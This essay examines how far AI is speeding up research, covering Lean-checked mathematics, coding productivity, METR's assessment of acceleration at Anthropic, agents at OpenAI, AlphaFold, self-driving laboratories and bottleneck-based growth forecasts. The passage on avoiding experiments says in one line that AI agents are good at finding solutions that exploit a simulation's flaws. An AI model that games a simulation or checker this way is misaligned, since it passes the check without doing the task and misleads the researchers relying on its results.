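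Some of the October manuscripts have no Lean proof and may contain errors. An expert who spent a week reading each of the 722 would need about 14 years to finish. Many experts can share the work, but only a few may know the subject of any one paper.

Famous problems get attention sooner than less famous ones. In November 2026 an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. By the end of that month, Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof had passed verification in Lean and that experts had gone through and understood it. Less famous results may wait much longer before other mathematicians build on them.

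### Checkable answers and judgement

Mathematics may also have sped up first because AI is unusually good at it. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many tasks and learns from its successes. This works best when a computer can immediately check whether an attempt succeeded, as it often can in mathematics and coding. Easy checking therefore makes AI more capable in a field and also saves researchers from waiting for an experiment. The progress in mathematics fits both explanations.

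METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has found that they do much better on checkable tasks than on those that need judgement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models can succeed about half the time on some checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

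It is hard to teach AI to choose research directions by reinforcement learning, because it may take months or years to learn whether a choice was good. People still made these choices after printing and computers arrived, and AI has so far taken over only some of them. A laboratory science that has sped up less than mathematics may therefore be held back by a shortage of good judgement as well as a shortage of experiments.

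### More code than finished software

Developers can write and test software entirely on a computer, but finishing a product takes more than writing code. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

Amdahl's law would give the same gap if writing code took 36% of the time needed for a release and became 2.8 times as fast. The rest of the time might go to deciding what to build, reviewing the code and fixing problems users find. But the gap could also mean that developers now write more code for each release, or start more projects they never finish.

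*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This suggests that quality held up, though people can only reverse a change after they notice a problem. Developers may also have split their work into smaller changes to meet the target. Even so, reviewers would have twice as many changes to check.

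Controlled experiments on programmers have become harder to run. METR (2026) reported that developers in its experiment were leaving out tasks they expected AI to help with a lot, so its estimate of the speed-up is probably too low.

Anthropic has reported that its staff were merging eight times as many lines of code as before. In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa considers what this could mean for researchers who used to spend half their time on code, if every advance needs fixed amounts of code and other work. If coding took no time at all, they could spend all their time on the other work and make twice as many advances. They would then need only twice as much code, which is less than the eightfold increase Anthropic reported.

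Kwa concludes that there are two main possibilities. Coding may have become at least 23 times faster while much of the extra code adds little, or it may have sped up less while additional code remains valuable. The first corresponds roughly to a θ below −1 in Jones's model and would mean that other research tasks are a serious bottleneck. Code output alone can't show which is right, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions.

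### Agent hours and experiments at OpenAI

AI research lies between mathematics and laboratory science. Its experiments run on computers, so nobody has to wait for cells to grow, but a single experiment may need many expensive chips for days or weeks.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. Research was not necessarily going three or four times as fast, because an hour in which an agent repeats a mistake counts as much as an hour in which it solves a problem, and several agents may be doing the same work. People still had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents did very little high-level planning.

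Success rates are a better measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. Results varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the code to run finished models.

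A successful task may do nothing to improve a model. Researchers have to design an improvement, build a test for it, run it at large scale and combine it with other changes. An experiment may also repeat an earlier one or test a poor idea.

OpenAI's November charts show lines of code per contributor rising about eightfold while experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, according to a comment on the forum LessWrong (Grendel1209, 2026, *Grendel1209's Shortform*). One likely reason is a shortage of chips. If a laboratory's chips can run 100 experiments a week, agents that propose 1,000 can help only by making those 100 more informative. But experiments may also have become larger, in which case counting them would understate the work done.

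OpenAI's September report contains a small natural experiment on computing capacity. In August, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models. The following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra experiments fell by 59%, but increased work on other models used about 85% of the freed chips. Researchers evidently had other experiments waiting, as one would expect if computing capacity were limiting their work. The evidence is limited, though, because a company has reason to keep expensive chips busy even when the next experiment isn't very useful.

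### The speed-up at Anthropic

METR tried to measure progress more directly at Anthropic. Its staff spent eleven weeks there interviewing employees and examining internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Their main measure was an index that combines models' scores on many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

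The estimate depends on how one measures progress. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. The tests also cover well-specified tasks, at which AI is strongest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that the redactions included its analysis of bottlenecks.

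New methods can also speed up progress without AI doing the research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that a similar index had already begun rising 90% faster in April 2024. That was around the time companies began developing reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. A near-doubling therefore does not by itself show that AI is automating AI research.

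Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out how much AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves if it really has doubled the pace. The calculation has three steps:

1. Models improve through better methods and through more computing power for training. If better methods alone caused the doubling, they must be improving more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3 times.
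2. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, progress is proportional to √(labour × computing power for experiments). With computing power unchanged, labour has to become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Researchers use up the easier improvements sooner when they work faster, so by now the figure may need to be about 10.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. That is reassuringly close, but people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

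The estimate depends heavily on the square root in the second step, which corresponds to θ = 0 in Jones's model. In that case, extra labour can always compensate for a shortage of computing power, though less and less efficiently. With θ = −1 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double the pace while computing power stayed the same. If the gain was 2 to 3 times and came only from labour, either θ must be above −1 for AI research or labour must have a greater weight than computing power.

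Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that labour has become much more productive without faster growth in computing power, and that this rules out the strongest bottleneck views. He still thinks it plausible that computing power will become a bottleneck later.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether labour deserves so much credit. When researchers can test more ideas, their company has more reason to buy chips for them. Once he allows for this extra computing power, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. His example uses the formula

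progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45.

With ten times the labour, progress would be about 3.5 times as fast. If the company also doubled its computing power for experiments, progress would be about 4.8 times as fast. Davidson and Tadepalli therefore disagree partly about how quickly Anthropic's research computing has grown. Outsiders can't settle that without the company's data. If Tadepalli is right, the speed-up is much weaker evidence that more thinking can speed up research without a matching increase in experiments.

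### AlphaFold and self-driving laboratories

In laboratory science, AI's best-known success is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of building blocks. Its predictions earned the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years, whereas AlphaFold often needs minutes. But AlphaFold depended on a great deal of laboratory work, because it learned from shapes that biologists had measured over about fifty years.

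The Innovation Growth Lab, which studies science and innovation policy, estimated in 2025 that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40% more new experimental protein structures. AlphaFold therefore seems to have helped with experiments more than it replaced them, partly because a predicted shape can help a biologist interpret X-ray measurements. The estimate may be too high if the laboratories that used AlphaFold were already more productive. More structures don't speed up medicine by the same amount, since a protein's shape doesn't show whether acting on that protein will help a patient. Clinical trials test that, and AI-discovered drugs have not yet done clearly better in them than other drugs.

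Materials science has a similar backlog. Researchers can now predict millions of new crystal structures by computer, but Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that someone still has to make and measure the materials. They warn that producing more hypotheses without more laboratory capacity will "merely shift the backlog to the laboratory bench".

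A self-driving laboratory is meant to speed up the bench work too. Software chooses an experiment, robots carry it out, and the software uses the result to choose the next one. In 2023 the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory ran for 17 days and reportedly made 41 of 58 target compounds. The following year, Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that in many cases the automated analysis had probably mistaken a disordered form of a known compound for a new one. The robots sped up the experiments, but the laboratory still needed people to recognise mistaken results.

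Robots can't speed up every part of an experiment. A machine that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time technician, but a sample that needs ten hours in a furnace still needs ten hours. DeBardeleben expects robotic laboratories to help most where researchers can standardise samples, instruments and procedures. They help less with unique observations, fieldwork or research that depends on large shared facilities.

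Tomašev and colleagues also consider whether AI could avoid new experiments. It could search existing medical records for promising treatments, for example, but such records mainly show correlations. Patients who take a drug may recover more often because they were healthier to begin with. Simulations allow more control, but they simplify the world, and AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's flaws. Tomašev and colleagues therefore recommend using records and simulations to discard weak ideas before an experiment rather than to replace it.

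Better ideas could make some experiments harder to arrange. If AI finds treatments suited to narrower groups of patients, each trial will have fewer people to recruit from and may take longer to fill.

### Four things that may stay scarce

DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, asks what would limit science if AI became better, faster and cheaper than people at nearly all research done on a computer. He names four things that would remain scarce and imagines a search for a material that can survive an extreme environment. The table's last column gives an assessment of how far better reasoning could help with each.

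| What stays scarce | In DeBardeleben's example | What better reasoning could do |
|---|---|---|
| Selection: deciding which questions and ideas to pursue | Simulations cut 10,000 candidates to 40, and the programme chooses six to make | Improve the choice a great deal |
| Physical access: getting samples, instruments and time to use them | Only two of the six fit the instrument schedule | Reduce the number of tests, but not supply a missing measurement |
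| Validation: deciding what the evidence supports | Researchers compare the measurements with calibration and processing records | Do much of the analysis if the records are good |
| Institutional choice: deciding what to fund, risk or act on | The project leader chooses between the most informative candidate and the most urgent one | Give advice, but not take responsibility |

AI is not yet very good at choosing among hypotheses. DeBardeleben describes a system that generated hypotheses by connecting concepts in a network. After a few hundred rounds, new concepts no longer took it further from its starting point, and it mostly found new links among concepts already in the network. In another study, AI methods for ranking hypotheses were far from reliable, even though the hypotheses came from published work. When Google's Co-Scientist system proposed biomedical hypotheses, experts chose which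 ones to test in the laboratory.

Poor selection could waste much of the benefit of easily generated ideas. Six candidates may each look promising but all depend on the same mistaken assumption. DeBardeleben therefore wants laboratories to reserve some capacity for experiments that could prove the whole programme wrong. He also suggests using several AI models with different starting assumptions, though models trained on similar data may make the same error.

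He considers the objection to his list that selection and validation consist largely of reasoning, so capable AI should make them easier too. He accepts that AI can improve the analysis, but replies that some decisions depend on things reasoning can't supply. These include the results of measurements nobody has made and the authority of an institution, which comes from public legitimacy and from people who can answer for its decisions.

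The reply is convincing about physical access but weaker on selection and validation. Lean has already made much of the checking in mathematics easy, and choosing experiments better could reduce the need for laboratory time. The more measurements good reasoning can make unnecessary, the less scarce they will be. DeBardeleben's employer, a national laboratory, would benefit if facilities became more important, since they are its main advantage, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

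Institutional limits are real, but people can change them, as the FDA did when it reviewed a Covid-19 vaccine in weeks instead of months.

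## Estimates of how much automated thinking would speed up research

The gain from automated thinking depends mainly on how many research tasks machines take over and on the bottleneck parameter, θ. Benjamin Jones's formula uses θ to predict a speed-up. It can also be used to estimate θ from a past speed-up, and that estimate could then help to predict the effect of AI.

### Inferring θ from a past speed-up

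Suppose a task takes up a share s of research spending until a new tool makes it almost free. If each dollar of research then produces η times as much progress as before,

θ = ln(1 − s) / ln[η(1 − s)]

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a task that took a third of spending, a lasting 2.25-fold gain gives ln(2/3)/ln(1.5), which is −1. A 1.5-fold gain makes the denominator zero, so θ is minus infinity and the tasks can't replace one another at all. No smaller gain fits the formula, because the money saved should pay for at least 1.5 times as much of the remaining work.

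| Lasting gain per dollar | θ if the task took 1/6 of spending | θ if it took 1/3 | θ if it took 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | −0.8 | Minus infinity | No value fits |
| 1.8 times | −0.4 | −2.2 | No value fits |
| 2.25 times | −0.3 | −1 | −5.9 |
| 3 times | −0.2 | −0.6 | −1.7 |
| 10 times | −0.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The result depends heavily on the share of spending, which is hard to find for old research and misleading for tools that make new kinds of research possible. If calculation took 2% of research budgets before computers, the formula would allow a gain of only about 4% at θ = −1. But physicists could not have run the Large Hadron Collider without computers, and nobody spent money on anything like it in 1940.

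If problems get harder over time, bottlenecks look stronger than they are. Suppose a tool made research 2.25 times as productive, but each advance took 25% more work by the end of the period. Research would appear only 1.8 times as productive, and θ would appear to be −2.2 instead of −1. If each advance took 50% more work, the tasks would seem unable to replace one another at all.

Changing budgets can mislead in either direction. In Jones's model, progress rises in proportion to total spending. If progress became 2.25 times as fast while spending rose by half, the gain per dollar was only 1.5 times, and anyone who forgot to adjust for spending would think the bottlenecks were weaker than they were. But the formula also assumes that laboratories move money to the slow tasks. If they can't, the gain from making a task free is only

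η = (1 − s)^(1/θ)

and a 2.25-fold gain implies θ = −0.5 instead of −1.

Long lags have much the same effect as harder problems. If only half the improvement had arrived by the time the data ended, a 2.25-fold gain would look like a gain of about 1.6-fold, and θ would appear to be about −5. A study of electric motors that ended in 1919 would have missed most of their benefit.

A single historical figure therefore gives a range for θ. For example, if automating a task that took a third of spending sped up research 1.8 times, θ is −2.2 at face value. It is −1 if each advance also took 25% more work, and −0.5 if, in addition, laboratories couldn't move their budgets. The choice of θ matters far more for extensive automation than for modest automation. If unlimited machines took over a quarter of today's human tasks, this range would put the maximum speed-up between about 2.7 and 8 times. If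 they took over 90%, it would be between about 50 and 3,400 times.

The American record as a whole can't provide even a range for θ. Research spending rose 23-fold while productivity growth was flat or falling, so progress per dollar fell, and no value of θ fits that decline. Estimating θ would first require an estimate of how much harder research had become, but the usual evidence for that is the same decline in progress per dollar.

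### What the published estimates measure

Some published estimates cover research in one field, and others cover growth of the whole economy. In the most detailed economic estimate, *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford simulate American growth as machines take over more tasks in both production and research. The economists Moll and Imas, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years. A forecast on the blog Bayesian Investor puts growth at 30% or more by 2040. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a simpler calculation by Jones.

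| Source | What AI does | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin Jones | Improves half of machine tasks without limit | Progress in a field, per dollar | Immediate | 1.44 times |
| Benjamin Jones | Takes over 90% of human tasks, with unlimited machines | Progress in a field, per dollar | Immediate | 225 times |
| Hebenstreit and colleagues | Helps with research, as in 2025 | Speed of biomedical research | 2025 | About 2 times |
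| Hebenstreit and colleagues | Does expert research with little supervision | Speed of separate biomedical tasks | Future, no date | Up to 100 times for cognitive tasks and 25 times for physical ones |
| Amodei | Does the work of millions of brilliant biologists | Progress in biology and medicine | 5–10 years after such AI arrives | About 10 times |
| METR | Helps researchers at Anthropic | Index of AI models' abilities | October 2025 to October 2026 | 1.9 times, mostly because of AI |
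| Conversable Economist, on Charles Jones | Replaces all cognitive labour | Size of the economy | One-off gain | 19% |
| Jones and Tonetti, baseline | Continues past patterns of automation | Annual US growth per person | By 2075 | 2.5%, up from 2% |
| Jones and Tonetti, fastest case | Makes all machines improve as fast as computers | Annual US growth per person | By 2040 | Nearly 10% |
| Moll and Imas | Improves very quickly, while its use spreads slowly | Annual economic growth | Next 10–15 years | 4–5% |
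| Bayesian Investor | Runs general-purpose robots from about 2030 | Annual economic growth | By 2040 | At least 30% |

The economic figures can't be converted directly into research speeds, because machines raise growth by producing goods as well as by making discoveries, and an important medical discovery may hardly affect national income. Current data also don't show which forecast is right. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, find that AI's effect on American productivity growth appears small so far, but even a fast forecast might imply a small effect in the first few years.

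### Biology and medicine

Amodei expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine within 5 to 10 years. He argues that a fairly small number of discoveries, such as CRISPR, drive much of this progress, and that the same few scientists often make several of them. If so, discovery depends heavily on skill, and much more skill could lead to many more discoveries. He does not forecast a hundredfold speed-up, because researchers would still have to build facilities and run some experiments one after another.

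Drug approvals give a rough idea of what his forecast would require. Paul and colleagues estimate that about 12% of the drugs that enter trials reach patients. If AI chose candidates so well that all of them succeeded, the same number entering trials would lead to about 8.5 times as many approvals. Only perfect choices could therefore come close to a tenfold gain, and companies would have to run many more late-stage trials.

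Making discovery, design and animal tests ten times as fast would cut the time needed to develop a drug only from Paul and colleagues' 13.5 years to about 8.5. This is compatible with Amodei's forecast, which concerns the number of advances each year, not the time each one takes. Once the first of the extra drugs arrived, ten times as many drugs could follow every year, provided there were enough patients and money for the trials.

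Trials might become shorter if drugs worked better. The number of deaths researchers need to observe falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, measured on a logarithmic scale. A trial of a drug that halves the death rate needs only about a tenth as many deaths as a trial of one that cuts it by a fifth. Past trials may therefore overstate how long future ones must take. This argument is weaker for slow diseases and for side effects that appear only after years of treatment.

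Hebenstreit and colleagues start from individual research tasks. They reviewed published results, many of them narrow, and estimated speedups of up to 100 times for cognitive work and 25 times for physical work. In one result, an AI system wrote Wikipedia-style scientific articles 75 to 300 times as fast as human editors, taking 8 minutes per article compared with the 10 to 40 hours that editors report. This comparison leaves out the time a researcher spends deciding what to read about, checking the article and using it.

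Figures for physical experiments often measure how many a laboratory completes, not how long each one takes. An automated chemistry system completed 688 experiments in 8 days, about 40 times as fast as a chemist who needs half a day for each. It ran 16 samples at once, so if all 16 places were in constant use, each experiment took about four and a half hours. Much of the gain therefore came from working in parallel and without breaks. That helps a chemist who has hundreds of compounds to test, but not one who needs the result of each experiment to plan the next.

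The way a project is organised can also greatly limit the time that automation saves. In a protein-engineering project that the review describes, automation cut the time from 6–12 months to 6 months, including shipping delays. The project's researchers thought better planning could reduce it to 2 months, and continuous operation to 1–2 weeks.

Hebenstreit and colleagues also interviewed eight senior biomedical researchers, who doubted that AI would greatly speed up designing and running experiments but thought large gains were plausible in writing, reviewing and publishing papers. All eight named the scientific community's slow adoption of new tools as a critical bottleneck. Eight people are a small sample, and researchers may underestimate tools they haven't used. Their doubts about experiments are still worth taking seriously, because they know about practical difficulties that a review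 of successful demonstrations is likely to miss.

Amodei's forecast and the estimates by Hebenstreit and colleagues rest partly on different assumptions about whether future researchers will do the same experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues leave out the possible replacement of biological experiments with simulations because its effect is hard to predict. Their figures therefore apply to faster versions of today's methods, while Amodei's forecast depends more on AI finding better ones.

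### How Jones and Tonetti get slow growth

In Jones and Tonetti's model, firms automate a task as soon as a machine costs no more than a person. The switch saves nothing at first, because the two cost the same. The benefit comes later, because machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their growth in total factor productivity up to 2023. This agrees with Benjamin Jones's finding that automating more tasks matters more than improving existing machines.

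This result depends on an uncertain history of automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how much of each task machines did in different years. By its estimates, machines did 33% of tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Jones and Tonetti call this a "heroic measurement", and a language model may easily miss a task that nobody writes about. The 87% also falls to 57% if bottlenecks are much stronger than they assume.

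Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of bottlenecks by the elasticity of substitution, σ, where θ = 1 − 1/σ. They set σ at 0.3, so θ is about −2.3. Their bottlenecks are therefore considerably stronger than those in Benjamin Jones's main examples, where θ is −1.

The model contains a feedback loop in which discoveries improve machines, machines raise output, and higher output pays for more research. Its approximate strength is

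(growth in human productivity + automation rate/(1 − σ)) / growth in total output.

The automation rate is the share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. If the strength is above 1, growth eventually explodes, as long as the share of tasks that people do keeps shrinking towards zero. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve by 0.5% a year and that output initially grows by 3% a year. In their baseline, the automation rate is 1.7%, so the strength is about 1, and incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. In their fastest case, the automation rate is 4% and the strength is about 2. In the equations, incomes then become infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some of the tasks.

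Changing θ alone would change the baseline a good deal. With θ = −1 (σ = 0.5), the same formula gives a strength of 1.3, so growth would eventually explode even if automation continued at its historical pace. Charles Jones's simpler calculation, which assumes that cognitive labour makes up 50% of the economy's inputs, is just as sensitive to θ. A gain of 19% implies a θ of about −4, whereas with θ = −1 the economy would double in size.

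The fastest case is based on the actual record of the computer industry. It is extreme because it applies that record to every industry from the start, so the simulation begins with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the American average.

The results have also changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti said in a February talk that bottlenecks would delay explosive growth by about 75 years, according to Balsinde (2026) in *Past Automation and Future AI*. In his May slides, Charles Jones raised the estimate of growth in the fastest case to 13% by 2040, and he and Tonetti published another version in November. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, according to 冷眸 (2026) in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of Jones's article on AI and growth. The February, March and May figures predate that job.

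### Computing power as a limit on AI research

The same reverse calculation can show whether computing power limits AI research. Suppose progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, and one cannot be traded for more of the other. Cotra estimated that methods had recently been improving 2 to 3 times as fast as before, and staff at Anthropic informally reported that AI had made them about 12 times as productive. If computing power stayed the same, those figures imply a θ between about −0.8 and −0.2. Even unlimited labour could then make progress only about 2.4 times as fast if θ is −0.8, but 32 times as fast if θ is −0.2.

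If Anthropic also doubled its computing power for experiments, a twofold gain would instead imply that labour can't replace computing power at all, and a threefold gain would imply a θ of about −1.6. Davidson and Tadepalli disagree about how quickly the company's research computing grew, so they also disagree about θ.

In the long run, it may matter more whether small experiments can reliably predict the results of large ones. If they can, researchers can test many ideas on small models with the same chips. Otherwise, they have to test ideas at full size, and experiments become more expensive with each new generation of larger models. Drug researchers face the same problem when they test drugs on mice and cells in dishes. Better reasoning could help find small tests that predict large results, but researchers would need some large experiments to check those tests.

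A shortage of chips is easier to relieve than a biological delay, since a company can buy more. But chipmakers can't expand quickly. TSMC's first Arizona factory took more than four years to begin volume production, so a shortage of chips could limit a sudden increase in AI researchers for several years.

### Why AI may differ from earlier tools

AI may be able to do a much larger share of research than earlier tools could, which would matter even if bottlenecks were as strong as before. Suppose computers made a tenth of research spending unnecessary and AI made four fifths unnecessary. With θ = −1, computers would have sped research up by a factor of 1.2, and AI would speed it up by a factor of 25. A small effect from computers is therefore weak evidence that AI's effect will be small too.

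The share of current spending that AI would have to make unnecessary to produce Amodei's tenfold gain depends on θ. If laboratories can move their budgets freely, the share is about 54% at θ = −0.5, 68% at θ = −1 and 80% at θ = −2.3. If tasks can't replace one another at all, it is 90%. An AI that only reads, calculates and writes is unlikely to reach these shares in drug development. One that also controlled robots and made many experiments unnecessary might.

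AI may also combine knowledge in ways a search engine cannot. Benjamin Jones thinks its ability to draw on many fields may be an essential advantage, now that researchers specialise so narrowly. His model captures this only roughly, because it treats finding a new combination of ideas as one task among others. A good combination may make several later tasks unnecessary, just as one patent ended Pfizer's long search for an antibiotic.

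Simulation could also reduce the number of experiments needed, as it did when Boeing designed the 787's wing. Its engineers could trust their calculations because they understood the equations of airflow and had decades of wind tunnel results to check them against. Biologists have no simulation of the whole human body that is as reliable. If AI helped them build one, the length of past clinical trials would become a poor guide to how long new ones would take, but nobody knows how many patients researchers would have to study first.

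In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) criticises an earlier version of Jones and Tonetti's model for leaving out much of what may be new about AI. In that version, output was 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Coey objects, among other things, that the model spreads innovation across all tasks, although companies have strong reasons to direct it at bottlenecks. This is reasonable, but companies had the same reasons in the past, and the historical figures already include the results of their efforts. The objection is persuasive only if AI makes it easier to solve problems that people have failed to solve.

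Coey also points out that the model has a single stock of ideas. It treats an advance in AI like any other advance, so it can't show AI improving itself first and then speeding up other research. The model also holds constant how much progress extra research effort produces and how far past discoveries make new ones easier or harder. AI could improve both by helping scientists find and combine earlier work. The model might therefore be right about the next twenty years of economic growth and still miss a large acceleration in AI research.

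Coey's other suggestions also concern work outside research. He would add "digital labor" that can grow much faster than the human workforce, and tasks that people and machines do together. If a machine makes a nurse twice as productive, nursing becomes less of a bottleneck even though a person still does it. Coey admits that suggesting such additions is much easier than building a model with them.

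Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but disputes its timetable. It expects robots to do general work as well as a typical person by about the end of the decade, whereas it reads Jones and Tonetti's baseline as putting this in the 2040s or later. If robots and AI did all the tasks that matter for growth, energy or some other resource would limit growth instead of human labour. It also objects that the paper's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from general-purpose AI.

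He relies partly on METR's finding that AI can complete longer and longer tasks, and argues that the pattern will extend to physical work. That is a large step, because METR mostly tests AI on software tasks. Robots also have to cope with worn parts, spills and unfamiliar buildings, and manufacturers would have to build millions of them to affect national growth. If he is right about robots, his forecast for research would follow more easily than his forecast for the economy, because laboratories need far fewer of them.

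Strong bottlenecks can also delay a large gain without reducing its final size. Suppose machines are 100 times as productive as people, θ is −1, and the amount of work on each task is otherwise fixed. Automating half of all tasks then doubles output, automating 90% multiplies it by about 9, and automating everything multiplies it by 100, so most of the gain comes from the last tenth of the tasks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) treats slow automation as one of the more compelling objections to explosive growth, but considers it unlikely to prevent such growth. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads quickly enough. In all of these cases, the forecast depends on when machines take over the last important tasks, which is hard to predict from past growth rates.

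### Why the gain may be smaller than expected

The last tasks to be automated may be hard to identify until machines have taken over the others. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. Charles Jones points out that there are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because they do more than read scans. He also notes that self-driving cars were still spreading gradually more than 20 years after a 2005 race for driverless cars. Research jobs also include tasks that few studies list, such as persuading patients to join a trial, noticing that a sample looks wrong, or repairing an instrument that no manual describes.

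New tools can also create work for people, as computers did in particle physics. Benjamin Jones expects AI to create checking work wherever one mistake can ruin a project, such as the design of a rocket or a building. AI that could reliably check its own work would remove much of this burden. Until then, a forecast based only on current tasks will overestimate the share of future research that machines can do.

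Slow fields would also limit progress toward broad goals such as longer lives. Suppose AI makes research ten times as fast in half of all fields and changes nothing in the other half. If the fields combine with θ = −1, overall progress becomes only about 1.8 times as fast.

Baumol's cost disease is a further bottleneck for the economy as a whole. Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates. It also requires companies to invest in the new production, automation to spread quickly through the whole economy, AI to avoid causing destructive cyber incidents, and automated research to produce very rapid technical progress. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

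They also suggest thinking about how much people's incomes will rise instead of how fast the economy will grow. Doubling incomes in 15 years takes annual growth of 4.7%, and raising them tenfold in that time takes 16.6%. This is a useful check on economic forecasts, but it is of little use for estimating the pace of research, which can speed up long before the economy does.

Political resistance is harder to express in a formula. Conversable Economist lists organisational and political change among the possible bottlenecks. Workers may oppose machines that threaten their jobs, and the public may not trust a medicine or a power plant that no person fully understands. Unlike the time a cell takes to divide, resistance may also grow as AI improves. American drug rules became stricter after disasters, and a serious accident with AI could lead to stricter rules for research that relies on it.

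But politics can also speed research up, as it did for the Covid-19 vaccines. AI might make cooperation easier by preparing applications, finding suitable trial sites and negotiating routine contracts. Forecasters who expect a large gain tend to assume institutions will change once the benefits become obvious, while sceptics tend to assume institutions will change about as slowly as in the past. The history of research supports both assumptions, depending on how urgent people thought the problem was.
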